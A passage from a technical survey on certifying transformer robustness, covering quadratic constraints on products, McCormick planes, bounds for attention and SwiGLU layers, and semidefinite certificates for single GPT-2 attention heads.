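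A similar argument shows that the constraint holds for every triple of numbers, whether or not $z=xy$. Take any nonzero $x$, $y$ and $z$, and set $t=z/(xy)$. Then $(tx)(ty)=tz$, so the scaled triple satisfies the product relation and $q(tx,ty,tz)\ge0$. Since $q(tx,ty,tz)=t^2q(x,y,z)$, it follows that $q(x,y,z)\ge0$. By continuity, this also holds when some of the numbers are zero, so including the constraint in the S-procedure has no benefit.

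Incremental constraints fail too. With $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the midpoints between the two inputs,

$$\Delta(xy)=\bar x\,\Delta y+\bar y\,\Delta x .$$

The midpoints can be any numbers, so $\Delta z$ can take any value unless $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are both zero.

Several products can satisfy an informative constraint together if their contributions cancel. Control researchers use this in models of incompressible flow, where the quadratic terms move energy between parts of the flow without changing the total. For example, if the terms $x_1x_2$ and $-x_1^2$ drive the states $x_1$ and $x_2$, then $x_1(x_1x_2)+x_2(-x_1^2)=0$ for every state. *Nonlinear Stability Analysis of Transitional Flows using Quadratic Constraints* (2020) adds this identity, called losslessness, to the stability condition for the linear part of a flow model. *Trapping Regions for Quadratic Systems with Generalized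 Lossless Nonlinearities* (2026) extends the method to models in which only a weighted sum cancels. According to *Regional Stability Analysis of Transitional Fluid Flows* (2021), losslessness is one of the few properties these terms have globally. The weight matrices of a transformer generally don't produce this cancellation.

### Constraints on a known range

Suppose that $x$ lies in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y,u_y]$, with midpoints $m_x,m_y$ and half-widths $\varepsilon_x,\varepsilon_y$. The simplest constraints limit the size of $z$: if $|x|\le X$, then $z^2\le X^2y^2$. Liao, Hemati and Seiler (2022), in *Quadratic Constraints for Local Stability Analysis of Quadratic Systems*, work through the disc $x^2+y^2\le1$, on which

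$$z^2\le\tfrac14(x^2+y^2),\qquad z^2\le x^2,\qquad z^2\le y^2 .$$

The first constraint is exact where $x=\pm y$ on the edge of the disc, but loose near the axes, where $z=0$. The second is exact on the line $x=0$ and the third on $y=0$, so it helps to give an optimizer all three.

Size bounds ignore the sign of $x$. Linear parameter-varying control, a branch of robust control, instead treats $x$ as an uncertain gain, a number between $l_x$ and $u_x$ that multiplies $y$. This gives a sector bound,

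$$(z-l_xy)(u_xy-z)\;\ge\;0,$$

because the left-hand side equals $(x-l_x)(u_x-x)y^2$. If the same $x$ multiplies every coordinate of a vector $y$, the constraint $(z-l_xy)^{\top}\Lambda(u_xy-z)\ge0$ holds for any symmetric matrix $\Lambda$ without negative eigenvalues. The optimizer can then choose a whole matrix of weights, whereas softmax allows only one. The same treatment suits selective state-space models, in which a factor computed from the input multiplies the state.

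Multiplying two range constraints gives a plane. For example, $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge0$ rearranges to the first of these four bounds, known as McCormick's planes:

$$xy\ge l_yx+l_xy-l_xl_y,\qquad xy\ge u_yx+u_xy-u_xu_y,$$
$$xy\le u_yx+l_xy-l_xu_y,\qquad xy\le l_yx+u_xy-u_xl_y .$$

Together, the planes enclose the smallest convex region that contains every possible triple $(x,y,z)$. The higher of the two lower planes is never more than $\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y$ below the product, so halving the ranges of both $x$ and $y$ cuts the largest error to a quarter.

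For differences, the midpoint identity is the better tool. Subtracting the part that is linear at the centre of the ranges leaves $(\bar x-m_x)\Delta y+(\bar y-m_y)\Delta x$, and hence

$$(\Delta z-m_x\Delta y-m_y\Delta x)^2\;\le\;(\varepsilon_x^2+\varepsilon_y^2)(\Delta x^2+\Delta y^2).$$

This is an incremental quadratic constraint for every pair of inputs in the rectangle.

Take $x$ between 1 and 3 and $y$ between 2 and 4. The table shows what each tool implies about the product at $(2,3)$ and about its change from there to $(2.1,3.1)$.

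| Constraint | Product at $(2,3)$; true value 6 | Change; true value 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Size bounds | $-8$ to 8 | $-16.4$ to 16.4 |
| Uncertain gain, using each factor in turn | 4 to 8 | $-3.8$ to 4.4 |
| McCormick's planes | 5 to 7 | $-1.3$ to 2.5 |
| Midpoint identity, limits on size only | – | $-0.7$ to 0.7 |
| Midpoint identity, centred | – | 0.3 to 0.7 |

McCormick's planes give good bounds on the product at a single point but loose bounds on its change between two nearby points, because they bound each point separately and their error does not shrink as the points get closer. The uncertain gain has the same weakness, since it can take different values at the two points.

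Lifting, which treats $x^2$, $xy$ and higher products as separate variables, can give tighter bounds. If a constraint may contain constants, the equation $z-xy=0$ is itself a quadratic constraint, so a program can use such equations to link the variables. Ataei's moment relaxation does this for attention, and sum-of-squares programs do it for polynomials of any chosen degree. The semidefinite program grows quickly, because 100 variables have 5,151 monomials of degree at most two and its matrix needs a row for each. Liao and colleagues write that earlier studies of fluid models used quadratic constraints instead of sum-of-squares methods to handle large systems.

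### Keeping the factors in range

Some feedback loops provably stay in the region where a local constraint holds. One example is $\dot x=-x+x^2$. For $|x|\le R$ the quadratic term satisfies $|x^2|\le R|x|$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}x^2=-2x^2+2x^3\;\le\;-2(1-R)x^2 .$$

If $R<1$, then $|x|$ decreases, so $x$ stays in the range and the constraint still holds. This proves convergence to zero from every starting point with $|x|<1$. The limit is exact for positive starting points, because $x=1$ is another equilibrium. The proof does not cover starting points below $-1$, which also converge. A larger region weakens the constraint. *An input-output inspired method for permissible perturbation amplitude* (2020) illustrates this with $f=a^2$, for which $f^2\le0.25a^2$ when $|a|\le0.5$ but only $f^2\le a^2$ when $|a|\le1$.

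For systems with many states, Liao and colleagues search for a matrix $P$ such that $x^{\top}Px$ decreases throughout the region where the constraints hold. They also require a level set of this function to fit inside the region. Every trajectory that starts in the level set then stays there and converges.

Shah and Cortés use the same idea to design a controller. In their systems, the next state contains products of the current state with the control input and with the output of a neural network applied to the control input. They treat the state as the uncertain gain because the controller can measure it. They assign a matrix of weights to each group of products and use slope restrictions to describe the network's activations. Solving the resulting matrix inequalities gives the controller and an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop converges.

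Shah and Cortés give an example with four states and two control inputs, in which small ReLU networks approximate two nonlinear functions of the inputs. They report better performance than an earlier controller that does not account for the networks. Their figures for the size of the ellipsoid are inconsistent. The trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the squared semi-axes, is 0.1959, but a four-dimensional ellipsoid inside the stated ball of radius 0.08 can have a trace of at most 0.0256. The figures would be consistent if 0.08 were the squared radius. Shah and Cortés warn that the method requires a lot of computation in high dimensions.

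### Query-key products in verifiers

A query-key product sums over the coordinates of a head, often 64. If the query and the key each stay within distance $r$ of a known centre, the product differs from its linear part by at most $r^2$. Bounding the 64 coordinate products separately allows an error of $64r^2$, because it lets every coordinate deviate by $r$ at once. Applying the midpoint identity to whole vectors, $\Delta(q^{\top}k)=\bar q^{\top}\Delta k+\bar k^{\top}\Delta q$, avoids the extra factor of 64. But no efficient method can be exact in general, since Ataei proved that finding the worst case is NP-hard when the query and a key both vary in boxes.

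Verifiers that propagate linear bounds still work one coordinate product at a time. They keep only one plane below each product and one above, because keeping both planes on each side would make the number of cases grow exponentially. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) always uses the left-hand plane of each pair shown earlier. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tightens the bounds on softmax but leaves tight bounds for the products to future work.

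Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, made the choice of plane adjustable. Let $a=(x-m_x)/\varepsilon_x$ and $b=(y-m_y)/\varepsilon_y$, which both lie between $-1$ and 1. Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a lower bound, and it has the form

$$m_yx+m_xy-m_xm_y+\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y\big(\alpha(a+b)-1\big),\qquad -1\le\alpha\le1 .$$

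If the inputs are spread evenly over the rectangle, the mean gap to the product is $\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y$ for every $\alpha$. The best $\alpha$ therefore depends on the property to be proved, and Huang and colleagues choose it by gradient descent.

Their other method takes a tangent plane to a convex quadratic lower bound and adjusts the point where they touch. The quadratic has $\tfrac12(a+b)^2-1$ in the last bracket and a smaller mean gap, $\tfrac23\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y$, but its tangents lose this advantage. The tangent at $a+b=s$ has $s(a+b)-\tfrac12s^2-1$ in the bracket. For $|s|\le1$, this plane lies below the weighted average with $\alpha=s$. For larger $|s|$, it is never above the one with $\alpha=1$ or $\alpha=-1$. So for any tangent, some weighted average is at least as good.

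The experiments support this. Huang and colleagues trained small transformers to classify the sentiment of sentences from Yelp reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). For each tested word, they computed the largest radius within which changes to its vector provably leave the prediction unchanged. The table gives the average radii in the Euclidean norm.

| Data, attention layers | Shi and colleagues | Tangent planes | Averaged planes |
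|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 |
| SST, 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 |
| SST, 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 |
| SST, 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 |

Averaged planes also gave the largest mean radius in the two other norms tested, but the gain over Shi and colleagues never exceeded about 10%. One query to the verifier took up to 100 seconds on a three-layer network, compared with 21 seconds for the older method.

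Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, derived the same family of planes differently. They write the lower of two upper planes as $U_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(U_1-U_2)$ and replace the ReLU with a line below it, whose slope they optimize. In the best cases, the certified radius was 3.6 times that of Shi and colleagues on six-layer models and about 2.7 times on TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model. The advantage grew with depth. The six-layer models used a normalization that does not divide by the standard deviation, which removes one of the hard operations.

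Liu and colleagues also tried a faster rule that picks one of the two planes by comparing the largest positive and negative values of $U_1-U_2$. In the paper's formulas, these values depend only on the ranges of $x$ and $y$ and always have the same magnitude, $(u_x-l_x)(u_y-l_y)$, so the rule has no basis for a choice. The reported gains of up to 1.8 times must therefore depend on a detail that the formulas omit.

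### Gated feedforward units

SwiGLU, the gated layer in many current language models, multiplies $\phi(p)$ by $q$, where $\phi$ is the swish and $p=a^{\top}w$ and $q=b^{\top}w$ are two linear functions of the normalized token $w$. If the weight vectors $a$ and $b$ are equal, one unit computes

$$p\,\phi(p)=\frac{p^2}{1+e^{-p}},$$

which is close to $p^2$ for large positive $p$. Its slope is about 20 at $p=10$ and 200 at $p=100$, so it has no global Lipschitz constant. The ratio of output to input also grows without limit, so the unit does not even have a finite gain, which attention does.

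The product $pq$ can grow quadratically even when the weight vectors $a$ and $b$ differ. Among inputs of norm $R$, the largest value of $|pq|$ is $R^2\|a\|\|b\|(1+|\cos\theta|)/2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $b$, so perpendicular vectors allow half the growth of parallel ones. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that the two vectors align steadily during training and attributes numerical overflow in 4-bit arithmetic to the resulting large values. Alignment can at most double the maximum, but it also makes large products more common, because $p$ and $q$ then tend to be large for the same tokens.

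Model designers have changed the gate to make training more stable, and some of these changes also restore a bound. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, use $q\,f(p)$ with

$$f(p)=\frac{p^{\,3/(\sqrt p+1)}}{1+e^{-p}}\qquad\text{for }p>0$$

and keep the swish for negative $p$. The function $f$ never exceeds about 5.3, so the output is at most 5.3 times $|q|$ and the unit has a finite gain. It still has no Lipschitz constant, because its slope in $p$ is $q f'(p)$ and $q$ can be arbitrarily large. A clipped version of SwiGLU, which they also tested, limits both factors. If both limits are $c\ge1$, the midpoint identity gives a global bound, $|\Delta(\phi q)|\le c|\Delta q|+1.1c|\Delta p|$.

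In models with 7.9 billion parameters, PowLU had the best score on 13 of 17 benchmarks, though many of the differences were small. When SwiGLU was trained in 8-bit arithmetic, clipping delayed sudden jumps in training loss but did not prevent them. Jiang and colleagues report that PowLU was more stable. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) tested a gate that rises to a peak and then falls. Training with this gate closely matched training with SwiGLU in models with 9 and 30 million parameters. Results from such small models are weak evidence about large ones, but neither experiment suggests that a language model needs an unbounded gate.

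### What normalization restores

Like attention, standard SwiGLU is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, as *Hista and Numca* (2026) points out. RMSNorm bounds the inputs, since a normalized token has length at most $R=\sqrt d$ if the learned scale is 1. For one unit, $|p|\le\|a\|R$ and $|q|\le\|b\|R$. The swish has slope at most about 1.1 and satisfies $|\phi(p)|\le|p|$, so the unit's Lipschitz constant on this set is at most $2.1R\|a\|\|b\|$.

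For the whole layer, the Jacobian is

$$W_D\big(\mathrm{diag}(\phi'(p)\odot q)\,W_G+\mathrm{diag}(\phi(p))\,W_U\big),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are now vectors with one entry per unit. If $r_G$ and $r_U$ are the lengths of the longest rows of $W_G$ and $W_U$, the Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\|W_D\|\,R\,\big(1.1\,r_U\|W_G\|+r_G\|W_U\|\big).$$

The bound grows linearly with the token's length, while the weight term in the bounds on attention grows quadratically. A semidefinite program could improve the linear bound by giving each unit its own weight, as LipSDP does for neurons.

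For $d=1{,}024$ and weight vectors of length 1, the bound for a single unit is 67. With $a=b$ the true constant is about 64, so the bound is nearly exact. But the slope gets that large only when the token points along one unit's weight vector. For a token in a random direction, $p$ is typically around 1 in size, and at $p=1$ the slope is 1.7.

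## Semidefinite bounds on single attention heads of GPT-2

The verifiers described so far give valid bounds but don't guarantee how close those bounds are to the true worst case. A large bound can therefore mean that the model is sensitive or that the method is weak. For a single attention head, Ataei proved a limit on the gap between the bound and the true worst case, and tested the method on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 blocks of 12 heads. The method is a semidefinite program with added exponential constraints, and its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation size.

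### The worst case of one head

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the normalized tokens that a head reads, and let token $i$ supply the query. Each token moves in a known set around its actual value, $x_j=\bar x_j+\delta_j$, where $\delta_j$ lies in a ball of radius $\rho_j$ or in a box. A fixed vector $c$ reads one number from the head's output,

$$f(x)=\sum_j a_jh_j,\qquad a=\sigma(s),\qquad s_j=x_i^{\top}Ax_j,\qquad h_j=c^{\top}W_OW_Vx_j ,$$

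where $W_O$ stands for this head's part of the output matrix. If $c$ is the difference between the output vectors of two candidate next words, $f$ is the head's direct contribution to the model's preference for one word over the other, with the scale of the final normalization held fixed.

The worst case $p^\star$ is the largest value of $f$ over all allowed inputs. A certificate is a number $r\ge p^\star$, and its gap is $r-p^\star$. To compare heads, Ataei divides the gap by the output's range, the difference between its largest and smallest values over the allowed inputs. This relative gap measures how much of the bound is due to the method.

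For small perturbations, the output's range is proportional to the radius $\rho$. Ataei calls a certificate first-order if its gap is also proportional to $\rho$, so that the relative gap does not shrink as $\rho$ does. A second-order certificate has a gap proportional to $\rho^2$, so its relative gap goes to zero as $\rho$ does.

The perturbations apply to the tokens after normalization. A certificate for a head in block 7 therefore does not cover how a change in the text passes through the first six blocks and the normalization layer.

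### When an exact answer is possible

If the query is fixed, an efficient algorithm finds the exact worst case. The output is a ratio of two sums, so it is at most $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)\;\le\;0 .$$

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so the algorithm maximizes each term separately and adds the results. The maximum sum decreases as $\lambda$ grows and crosses zero at $\lambda=p^\star$, so bisection finds $p^\star$. For a token in a ball, the pair $(s_j,h_j)$ fills an ellipse, and the algorithm needs to check at most five points on its boundary. Ataei solved 17,280 such problems on GPT-2 in a median of 0.13 seconds each. The algorithm also returns an input that attains the worst case.

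The same method handles word substitutions when each token has an explicit list of candidates. It solves one fixed-query problem for each candidate of the query token and keeps the largest result. Ten tokens with ten candidates each give ten billion possible inputs, but the method solves only ten problems. In the first block of GPT-2, a token's vector depends only on its word and position, so these lists correspond directly to text. In later blocks, it also depends on other tokens.

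The NP-hardness mentioned earlier, for a query and a key that both move in boxes, already holds with only two tokens. Ataei's proof uses the maximum cut of a graph, the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when every node is assigned to one of them. A simple version of the construction starts with a matrix $Q$ that has one row per edge, with $1$ at one endpoint, $-1$ at the other and zeros elsewhere. Let $u'$ assign $1$ or $-1$ to each node. A row of $Qu'$ is $\pm2$ if its edge is cut and $0$ if not. Choosing the signs in $u$ to match, the largest value of $u^{\top}Qu'$ is twice the maximum cut. (The proof itself uses a matrix by Alon and Naor with two rows per edge, which doubles this number.)

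The construction then puts $u$ into the query token and $u'$ into the other token. It chooses $A$ so that their logit is $u^{\top}Qu'/T$, where $T$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $Q$. The query's logit with itself is zero, and the values are fixed at 1 for the other token and 0 for the query. The output is then

$$f=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u^{\top}Qu'/T}} ,$$

which increases with $u^{\top}Qu'$. The entries of $u$ and $u'$ may vary between $-1$ and $1$, but the maximum is at a corner of the box, where all are $\pm1$. In a triangle, at most two of the three edges can be cut, so the largest logit is $4/6$ and the worst-case output is 0.66. In a square, all edges can be cut, and the output reaches 0.73. An efficient method for the head's exact worst case would therefore solve the maximum-cut problem for every graph.

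Even approximating the worst case is hard once the logits can vary by a constant amount. Ataei considers two-token heads whose logit varies over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always return an upper bound that exceeds the worst case by at most 1/200 of the output's range. The proof divides $u^{\top}Qu'$ by a good estimate of its maximum instead of by $T$, so that the logit range is about the same for every graph. A bound this accurate would determine the maximum cut to within 4%, and Håstad proved that no polynomial-time method can do this unless P = NP.

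| What can vary | Worst case for one head |
|---|---|
| Logits in independent intervals, values fixed | exact, by sorting the values |
| Keys and values in balls or boxes, query fixed | exact, by bisection |
| Every token, each from its own list | exact, one fixed-query problem per candidate query |
| Query and key in boxes | NP-hard |
| Query and key in boxes, logit range between 1.12 and 2 | no efficient bound within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP |
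| Query and several keys in balls | unknown |

The hardness proofs rely on boxes because the corners of a box encode the cuts. The GPT-2 tests with a moving query use balls, so the proofs don't show that the tested problems are hard.

### What logit intervals can prove

A simple way to certify a head is to bound each logit by an interval, convert these intervals into intervals for the attention weights, and combine the worst allowed weights with the largest value of each token. Ataei solves this problem with a greedy algorithm that moves weight from tokens with low values to tokens with high ones. The algorithm takes 1.4 seconds for a million keys once the intervals are known. But the certificate is only first-order, because it ignores that the same token movement changes both the logit and the value.

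Suppose that one token has logit $t/2$ and value $1-2t$, where $|t|\le\rho$, and a second token has logit 0 and value 0. The output is $(1-2t)/(1+e^{-t/2})$. For $\rho=0.1$, the output is largest at $t=-0.1$, where the value is 1.2, the attention weight is 0.4875 and the output is 0.585. The interval method multiplies the value 1.2 by the largest weight, 0.5125, which occurs only at $t=0.1$, and returns an upper bound of 0.615. The difference between this bound and the true maximum is 17% of the output's range, and it is still 15% at $\rho=0.01$.

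No other method that uses only these intervals can give a tighter bound here. If the token had two independent coordinates, one for its logit and one for its value, the intervals would be the same and the output could reach 0.615.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) proved the general form of this limit. Its method uses the sorting procedure described earlier for logits in independent intervals. The method is exact because the weighted average is a ratio of two linear functions of the variables $y_j=e^{s_j}$. This ratio is monotone in each $y_j$ with the others fixed, so some optimum has every logit at an end of its interval. Because an actual choice of logits attains the optimum, any tighter bound would be false for some head with the same intervals and weights in the average.

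Rezazadeh and Davoodi built this step into CROWN, a verifier that bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions, then substitutes these bounds backwards to bound the output by linear functions of the input. They tested small attention models on images of handwritten digits, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.03. For a model that distinguishes two digits from 16 image patches, the share of correctly classified images with a certificate rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With ten digits and pixel changes of up to 0.02, it rose from 3.3% to 12.9%.

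On a block with a residual connection, the method with exact softmax bounds certified fewer images than α-CROWN at a pixel change of 0.03 (33.7% against 41.0%) but more at 0.05 (16.3% against 6.7%). α-CROWN is a version of CROWN that optimizes the slopes of its linear bounds. The method took about 0.07 seconds per trial, compared with 3.7 for α-CROWN. In a controlled test with one attention row, the remaining gap was 0.205, of which 0.157 came from bounding the values separately from the logits. Ignoring the coupling between logits and values therefore accounted for more of the gap in this test than the remaining error in the logit intervals.

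Linear bounds can preserve part of this coupling, because the bounds on logits and values refer to the same input. Shi and colleagues propagate such bounds but split softmax into exponentials, a reciprocal and products, so an error in one step widens the range for the next. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds each attention weight by one linear function of all the logits. A weight is smallest at a known corner of the logit intervals. The lower bound starts there and assigns each logit the smaller of the tangent slope at the corner and the chord slope along that logit's interval.

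Zhang and colleagues report certified radii up to 3.24 times those of Shi and colleagues, but the largest ratio in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison is 2.91, and most ratios there are below 1.5. The tested models omit the division in layer normalization.

But the printed formulas do not always give a valid bound. For example, if the first of two logits lies between 0 and 2 and the second between $-2$ and 0, the first weight is smallest when both logits are zero, where it equals 0.5. Moving either logit to the other end of its interval raises the weight by 0.381. The formulas add these two increases, which gives a lower bound of 1.26 at $(2,-2)$, although the actual weight there is 0.982. The proof would need each logit to have at least as much effect after the others have moved, and this fails as the weight approaches 1. Rezazadeh and Davoodi report that the original code is not public,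 and they wrote their own version for comparison. If the original program uses the printed formulas, its reported radii are not certificates.

### Tying attention weights to values

Ataei's second-order certificate explicitly represents the products of attention weights and token movements. On the example with $t$, it recovers the true worst case to solver precision.

The first step again bounds every logit, using small semidefinite programs. On GPT-2, the resulting intervals are narrower than those from multiplying norms by a median factor of 3.3. The logit bounds also give an interval $[a_j^{\mathrm{lo}},a_j^{\mathrm{hi}}]$ for each attention weight.

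The program next represents softmax by writing each attention weight as $a_j=e^{t_j}$, where $t_j=s_j-\log\sum_le^{s_l}$. This equation is not a convex constraint, so the program replaces it with two inequalities. The lower one, $a_j\ge e^{t_j}$, is convex, and the program keeps it exactly. Solvers handle it through the exponential cone, a standard convex set built from the exponential function. The upper inequality bounds $a_j$ by the secant, the straight line between the ends of the exponential curve on the interval for $t_j$. If this interval has width $w_j$, the secant is at most $a_j^{\mathrm{hi}}w_j^2/8$ above the curve. For a weight between 0.30 and 0.33, the error is below 0.0004, much less than the 0.03 width of that range.

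The third step connects the weights to the tokens. Put all token movements $\delta_j$ and attention weights $a_j$ into one vector $\xi$, and form the moment matrix

$$X=\begin{bmatrix}1\\ \xi\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1\\ \xi\end{bmatrix}^{\top}.$$

Its entries include every product $a_j\delta_j$ and every product of two token movements. Writing $h_j=\bar h_j+g^{\top}\delta_j$, where $\bar h_j$ is the value of the unperturbed token, turns the output into

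$$f=\sum_j\big(\bar h_ja_j+g^{\top}(a_j\delta_j)\big),$$

which is linear in the entries of $X$. The logits are linear in them too, because their only nonlinear part is $\delta_i^{\top}A\delta_j$. A real input gives a matrix of rank one, but this condition is not convex. The program drops it and requires only that $X$ have no negative eigenvalues.

Further constraints limit the entries. For example, the quadratic constraint

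$$(a_j-a_j^{\mathrm{lo}})(a_j^{\mathrm{hi}}-a_j)\ge0$$

becomes linear once $a_j^2$ is an entry of $X$. The dual of the program assigns a multiplier to each constraint, as the S-procedure does, and any feasible choice of multipliers proves an upper bound.

Numerical solvers satisfy the conditions only approximately, so their output can fall slightly below the true worst case. In a preliminary run on synthetic heads, this happened in 230 of 60,154 semidefinite programs. Ataei therefore computes a corrected bound from the solver's multipliers, with an allowance for rounding errors. All semidefinite results on GPT-2 use this correction.

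### Why the gap shrinks with the square of the radius

Ataei bounds the gap by comparing the program's solution with a real input, obtained by reading the token movements from the first row of $X$. The comparison gives

$$r-p^\star\;\le\;K+\eta R+\tfrac12\sum_j\big(a_j^{\mathrm{hi}}-a_j^{\mathrm{lo}}\big)\nu_j .$$

The term $K$ limits the effect of the secants. Its size is of order $\rho^2$, since each logit interval has a width proportional to $\rho$ and the secant error grows with the square of that width. The values decide how much of this error matters. Let $d_j=a_j-e^{t_j}$ be the program's excess weight on token $j$, $\sigma_j$ the softmax weight for the same logits, and $\bar h$ the average value under these softmax weights. Since both sets of weights sum to one,

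$$\sum_j(a_j-\sigma_j)h_j=\sum_jd_j(h_j-\bar h).$$

Excess weight on a token with a below-average value lowers the output, so it cannot loosen an upper bound.

In the second term, $\eta$ is the largest possible size of $\delta_i^{\top}A\delta_j$, and $R$ is half the range of the values. Since $\delta_i^{\top}A\delta_j$ is a product of two token movements, $\eta$ is of order $\rho^2$. The second term is zero when the query is fixed.

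The last term is needed because the matrix entry for $a_j\delta_j$ can differ from the product of the entries for $a_j$ and $\delta_j$. The eigenvalue condition bounds this difference as a covariance is bounded, by the product of two standard deviations. The quadratic constraint on $a_j$ keeps the first standard deviation below half the width of the weight's interval, and $\nu_j$, the largest change in the value of token $j$, bounds the second. Both factors shrink with $\rho$. When Ataei weakened the constraint on $a_j$ in tests on synthetic heads, the gap shrank only slightly faster than $\rho$.

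The constants depend on the size of the tokens and matrices, but not explicitly on the context length. The quadratic order in $\rho$ is the best possible for this program. Ataei constructs a head with two keys and a fixed query for which the gap stays above a fixed multiple of $\rho^2$ as $\rho$ shrinks. One key moves in a disc, with its logit changing along one axis and its value along the other.

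### Results on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested all 144 heads on five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. Every token a head read, including the query, could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed percentage of the token's norm. The vector $c$ pointed in the direction of the head's unperturbed output. The table gives median relative gaps when the query is the fifth token, so each head reads five tokens. The versions of CROWN in this comparison use the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues.

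| Radius, share of token norm | Moment matrix | Intervals only | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 20.5% | 8.3% | 7.2% |
| 0.2% | 1.9% | 21.3% | 18.6% | 15.9% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 23.3% | 63.6% | 52.7% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 26.9% | 217% | 172% |

Across the three smallest radii, the moment-matrix certificate's gap grew as the radius to the power 2.04 in the median case, close to the predicted exponent of 2. The interval certificate's exponent was 1.06. At a radius of 1%, also including queries at the ninth and thirteenth tokens raised the median relative gap to 13.5%.

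With a moving query, the true worst case is unknown, so these gaps are measured from the largest output found by local search and may be slightly overstated. With a fixed query, Ataei could use the exact worst case. The median relative gap was 0.4% at a radius of 0.2% and 4.8% at 2%, and the power was again 2.04. Local search almost matched the exact worst case in all these tests, so the gaps came from the relaxation rather than a weak search.

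The certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons. With a fixed query, CROWN's gap was typically 4.4 to 4.7 times as large as the certificate's. With a moving query, this factor rose from 7.8 at a radius of 0.1% to 22 at 1%. CROWN's measured gap also shrank at least as fast as the square of the radius, so the certificate's advantage in practice is a smaller constant. There is no proof that CROWN's gap shrinks at this rate in general.

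CROWN takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per head. With a moving query, the semidefinite program took a median of 22 seconds at the fifth token and over six minutes at the thirteenth, because its matrix grows with the number of tokens. Ataei had already reduced each token from 768 coordinates to the 192 that can affect a head's output, without changing the bound. A weaker program with one small matrix per key keeps the same theoretical guarantee, but its accuracy is untested.

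The tested radii are small because GPT-2's logits are very sensitive. At a radius of 0.1%, the least certain attention weight in a typical test has an upper limit about 1.3 times its lower limit. At 1%, the ratio is about 14. Second-order accuracy is not very informative when weights are this uncertain, and the relaxation was also loose in this range on synthetic heads.

Splitting the logit intervals and certifying each part separately recovers much of the lost accuracy. On one prompt at a radius of 1%, solving 24 semidefinite programs per head reduced the median relative gap from 8.7% to 2.0%. This much computation is practical for a few tokens but not for a long context.

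These results come from a single-author preprint, though the code and the exact worst cases are public. They cover only short prompts and one small model. Larger models can have more sensitive logits, which would shrink the radius at which the bounds are useful. Their logits can also be less sensitive if the architecture limits the size of queries and keys.

### The cost of bounding one operation at a time

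CROWN bounds each nonlinear operation separately. Ataei proved that this loosens the bounds in a way that better slopes cannot fix. For example, the maximum of $\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2$ on the disc of radius 1 is 1. A linear upper bound on $\delta_1^2$ must be at least 1 at $\delta_1=-1$ and $\delta_1=1$, so it is at least 1 at the midpoint too. The same holds for $\delta_2^2$, so the combined bound is at least 2 at the centre of the disc, where the function is zero.

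More generally, let the second-order part of a computation be $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, a sum of squares from separate operations. On a ball of radius $\rho$,

$$\text{true maximum}=\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}(H),\qquad \text{separate linear bounds}\ge\tfrac12\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue and the trace is the sum of all eigenvalues. Separate bounds allow every operation to reach its own maximum at once, but one perturbation usually cannot achieve this. The moment relaxation gives the eigenvalue exactly because one matrix contains all the squares.

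Ataei measured how loose separate bounds are across parts of GPT-2 that include a whole block. One token at the block's input was perturbed, and the output was what a head in the next block reads. Subtracting the value and the linear part at the unperturbed input leaves a remainder that is nearly quadratic for small perturbations. In 132 tests, the sum of the separate maxima was 33 to 722 times the true second-order maximum, with a median of 140. The ratio of trace to largest eigenvalue, which had a median of 11, accounts for part of this factor. The rest arises because separate bounds ignore cancellation between operations and assume that both factors of a product can peak together.

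CROWN's actual bounds were looser still, at 1.26 to 2.34 times the sum of the separate maxima for radii up to 0.1%. The theory also predicted which remainders CROWN would bound most loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between predicted and measured looseness. Most of the excess came from the feedforward activation and the products of attention weights and values.

The factor of 140 applies only to the remainder, which is small next to the linear part when perturbations are small, so it does not mean that CROWN overestimates the total change across a block by that factor. The remainder matters more as perturbations grow or pass through several blocks. The moment relaxation avoids summing separate maxima within one head, and Ataei leaves extending it to whole blocks for future work.

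## Layer normalization and RMSNorm

Ataei's certificates leave out the normalization layer before each head, and including it requires a constraint for that layer. RMSNorm and layer normalization both satisfy an incremental quadratic constraint for all inputs, but they can magnify differences between very small tokens by a factor of several hundred.

### The Jacobian of RMSNorm

Leaving out the learned vector $g$, RMSNorm maps a token $x$ with $d$ coordinates to

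$$y=\frac xr,\qquad r=\sqrt{\|x\|^2/d+\epsilon}.$$

The root-mean-square (RMS) size of $x$ is $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, so $r$ is close to the RMS size for ordinary tokens and never falls below $\sqrt\epsilon$. The gradient of $r$ is $x/(dr)$, which gives the Jacobian

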